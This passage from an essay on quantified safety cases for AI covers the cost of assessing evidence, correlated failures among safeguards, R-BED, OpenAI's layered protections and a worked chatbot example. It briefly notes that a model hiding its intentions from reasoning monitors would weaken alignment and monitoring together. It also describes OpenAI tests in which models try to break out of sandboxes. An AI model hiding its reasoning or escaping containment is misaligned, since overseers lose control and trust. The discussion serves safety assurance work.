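|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 971 | 14 |
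| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 |

Diemert and Weber calculated these hours from a model rather than by timing people doing the work. They assume that each judgment about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, that each decision about how belief passes up the argument takes 30 seconds, and that software defaults handle four in five steps. Judging the 132 pieces of evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus, so if each judgment took an hour, the total would be more than 130 hours.

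The estimate does not include the time needed to find which pieces of evidence depend on each other. Checking all 8,646 pairs among the 132 pieces, at 30 seconds a pair, would take another 72 hours. It would be quicker to label each piece with the dataset, model version and team that produced it, and check only the pairs that share a label.

Some of Certus's shortcuts contain an assumption about dependence. One gives a claim the lowest belief among the claims below it. Certus's levels are fuzzy sets, but for ordinary probabilities this rule would be the upper Fréchet bound. It would give the seven-day claim a probability of up to 0.6, whereas the sum of doubts gives zero.

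### What AI developers state about dependence

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The analyst may not assume that controls are independent without evidence. If two controls fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 and there is no such evidence, the analyst must report a joint failure probability between 0 and 0.1, rather than the 0.02 obtained by assuming independence and multiplying. The analyst also may not record the remaining risk as zero, and must instead give an upper bound or state that no estimate is possible.

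Srivastava treats two controls as possibly correlated "unless a test with both degraded shows otherwise". Such a test can show what gets through when both controls are weak, and may expose a component they share. It does not show how often both would fail on the same request in normal use. Measuring that requires counting joint failures.

R-BED's method for measuring a single control is more useful here because it estimates a conditional probability directly. The analyst takes cases where the model has already failed and compares how often harm follows with the control on and with it off. In an invented example, harm follows in 12 of 40 cases without the control and in 1 of 80 with it. The raw counts suggest that the control removes 96 per cent of the harm, but after allowing for the small samples, Srivastava credits it with only 59 per cent. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested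 whether the framework leads to better decisions.

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for its most capable models. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" that it cannot yet make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The article gives no probability that all three protections fail together and no assumption about their dependence.

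OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and says that if one fails, others help to prevent harm or alert staff. But two of these layers, alignment and monitoring, could fail together. OpenAI explains that monitors work better when a model writes out its intentions in its reasoning. If a model learned to hide its intentions, alignment would have failed and monitoring would be weaker too.

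OpenAI also runs a test that doesn't assume safeguards fail independently. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside the research environment, past sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. An escape would mean that every safeguard in its path had failed together. A safety case could report the number of attempts and escapes, although a result of no escapes would cover only the kinds of attack that those models tried.

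Companies that build products on these models have less evidence to work with. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, apply Assurance 2.0 to an imaginary robotics firm that wants to use an AI coding agent. They find that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but developers do not currently supply one. A customer who buys an agent from one company and a monitor from another therefore has no simple way to check whether the evidence for both came from similar tests. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier may update a model in ways the customer cannot control. One update can then cast doubt on every claim that relied on tests of the old version.

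Touzet and colleagues suggest a way to make such assumptions visible. Regulators would require developers to model dependence in their risk estimates, independent experts would audit the models, and the regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

### Do the numbers mislead?

Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of expressing confidence as a number and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could reliably represent the qualitative information behind a claim. Barrett and colleagues also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that researchers usually illustrate methods for quantifying confidence with examples instead of testing them, and that some of the methods give implausible results.

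Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 applies numbers only to arguments that have already passed a check of their logic, and that its rules are conservative. They still advise against relying on the absolute values, and recommend using the numbers to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work would help. A company that follows this advice cannot use the method to show that its confidence exceeds 95 per cent.

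Getting the initial numbers is difficult too. Barrett and colleagues propose a panel of language models that act as experts and revise their estimates in rounds. Their estimates are easier to reproduce than a human panel's, but models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the size of the panel suggests.

Another complaint is that both rules penalise thoroughness, because splitting one claim into five, each with some doubt, usually lowers the overall confidence. Assurance 2.0 lets the author raise the figure by hand to compensate. But suppose an assessor had a doubt of 0.05 about the original claim and now has the same doubt about each of its five parts. The total could be as high as 0.25, so either the first figure was too optimistic or some of the new ones are too pessimistic. Adjusting the result by hand hides this inconsistency, when the assessor could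 instead find out which estimate was wrong.

The numbers are most useful for showing which claim to work on. In the seven-day example, the monitoring has by far the largest doubt of the three steps, and raising confidence in it from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift the product from 0.2 to 0.3. The sum of doubts is a poor guide in such a weak case, because the lower bound it gives on confidence stays at zero until the total doubt falls below 1.

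For the chatbot, an assessor might write down these doubts (the figures are invented):

| Claim | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests | 0.02 |
| The monitor misses at most 5% | 0.02 |
| Human review fails on at most 5% | 0.05 |
| The three fail independently | 0.30 |

If all four claims are true, at most one harmful request in 8,000 gets a harmful answer, which is within the limit of one in 5,000. The doubts add up to 0.39, so the assessor can be at least 61 per cent confident that the chatbot meets the limit. Most of the doubt comes from the independence claim, which a safety case without numbers might never have mentioned.

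The company could replace the last three claims with the earlier testable requirement that the monitor and the reviewers both fail on at most 0.4 per cent of the requests that the filter misses. If the filter missed about 750 requests and none led to a harmful answer, that would support the requirement with roughly 95 per cent confidence. The total doubt would then be 0.07, so the assessor could be at least 93 per cent confident. The doubt of 0.30 about independence was only a guess, but independence would have been the weakest claim in the table at any doubt above 0.05.
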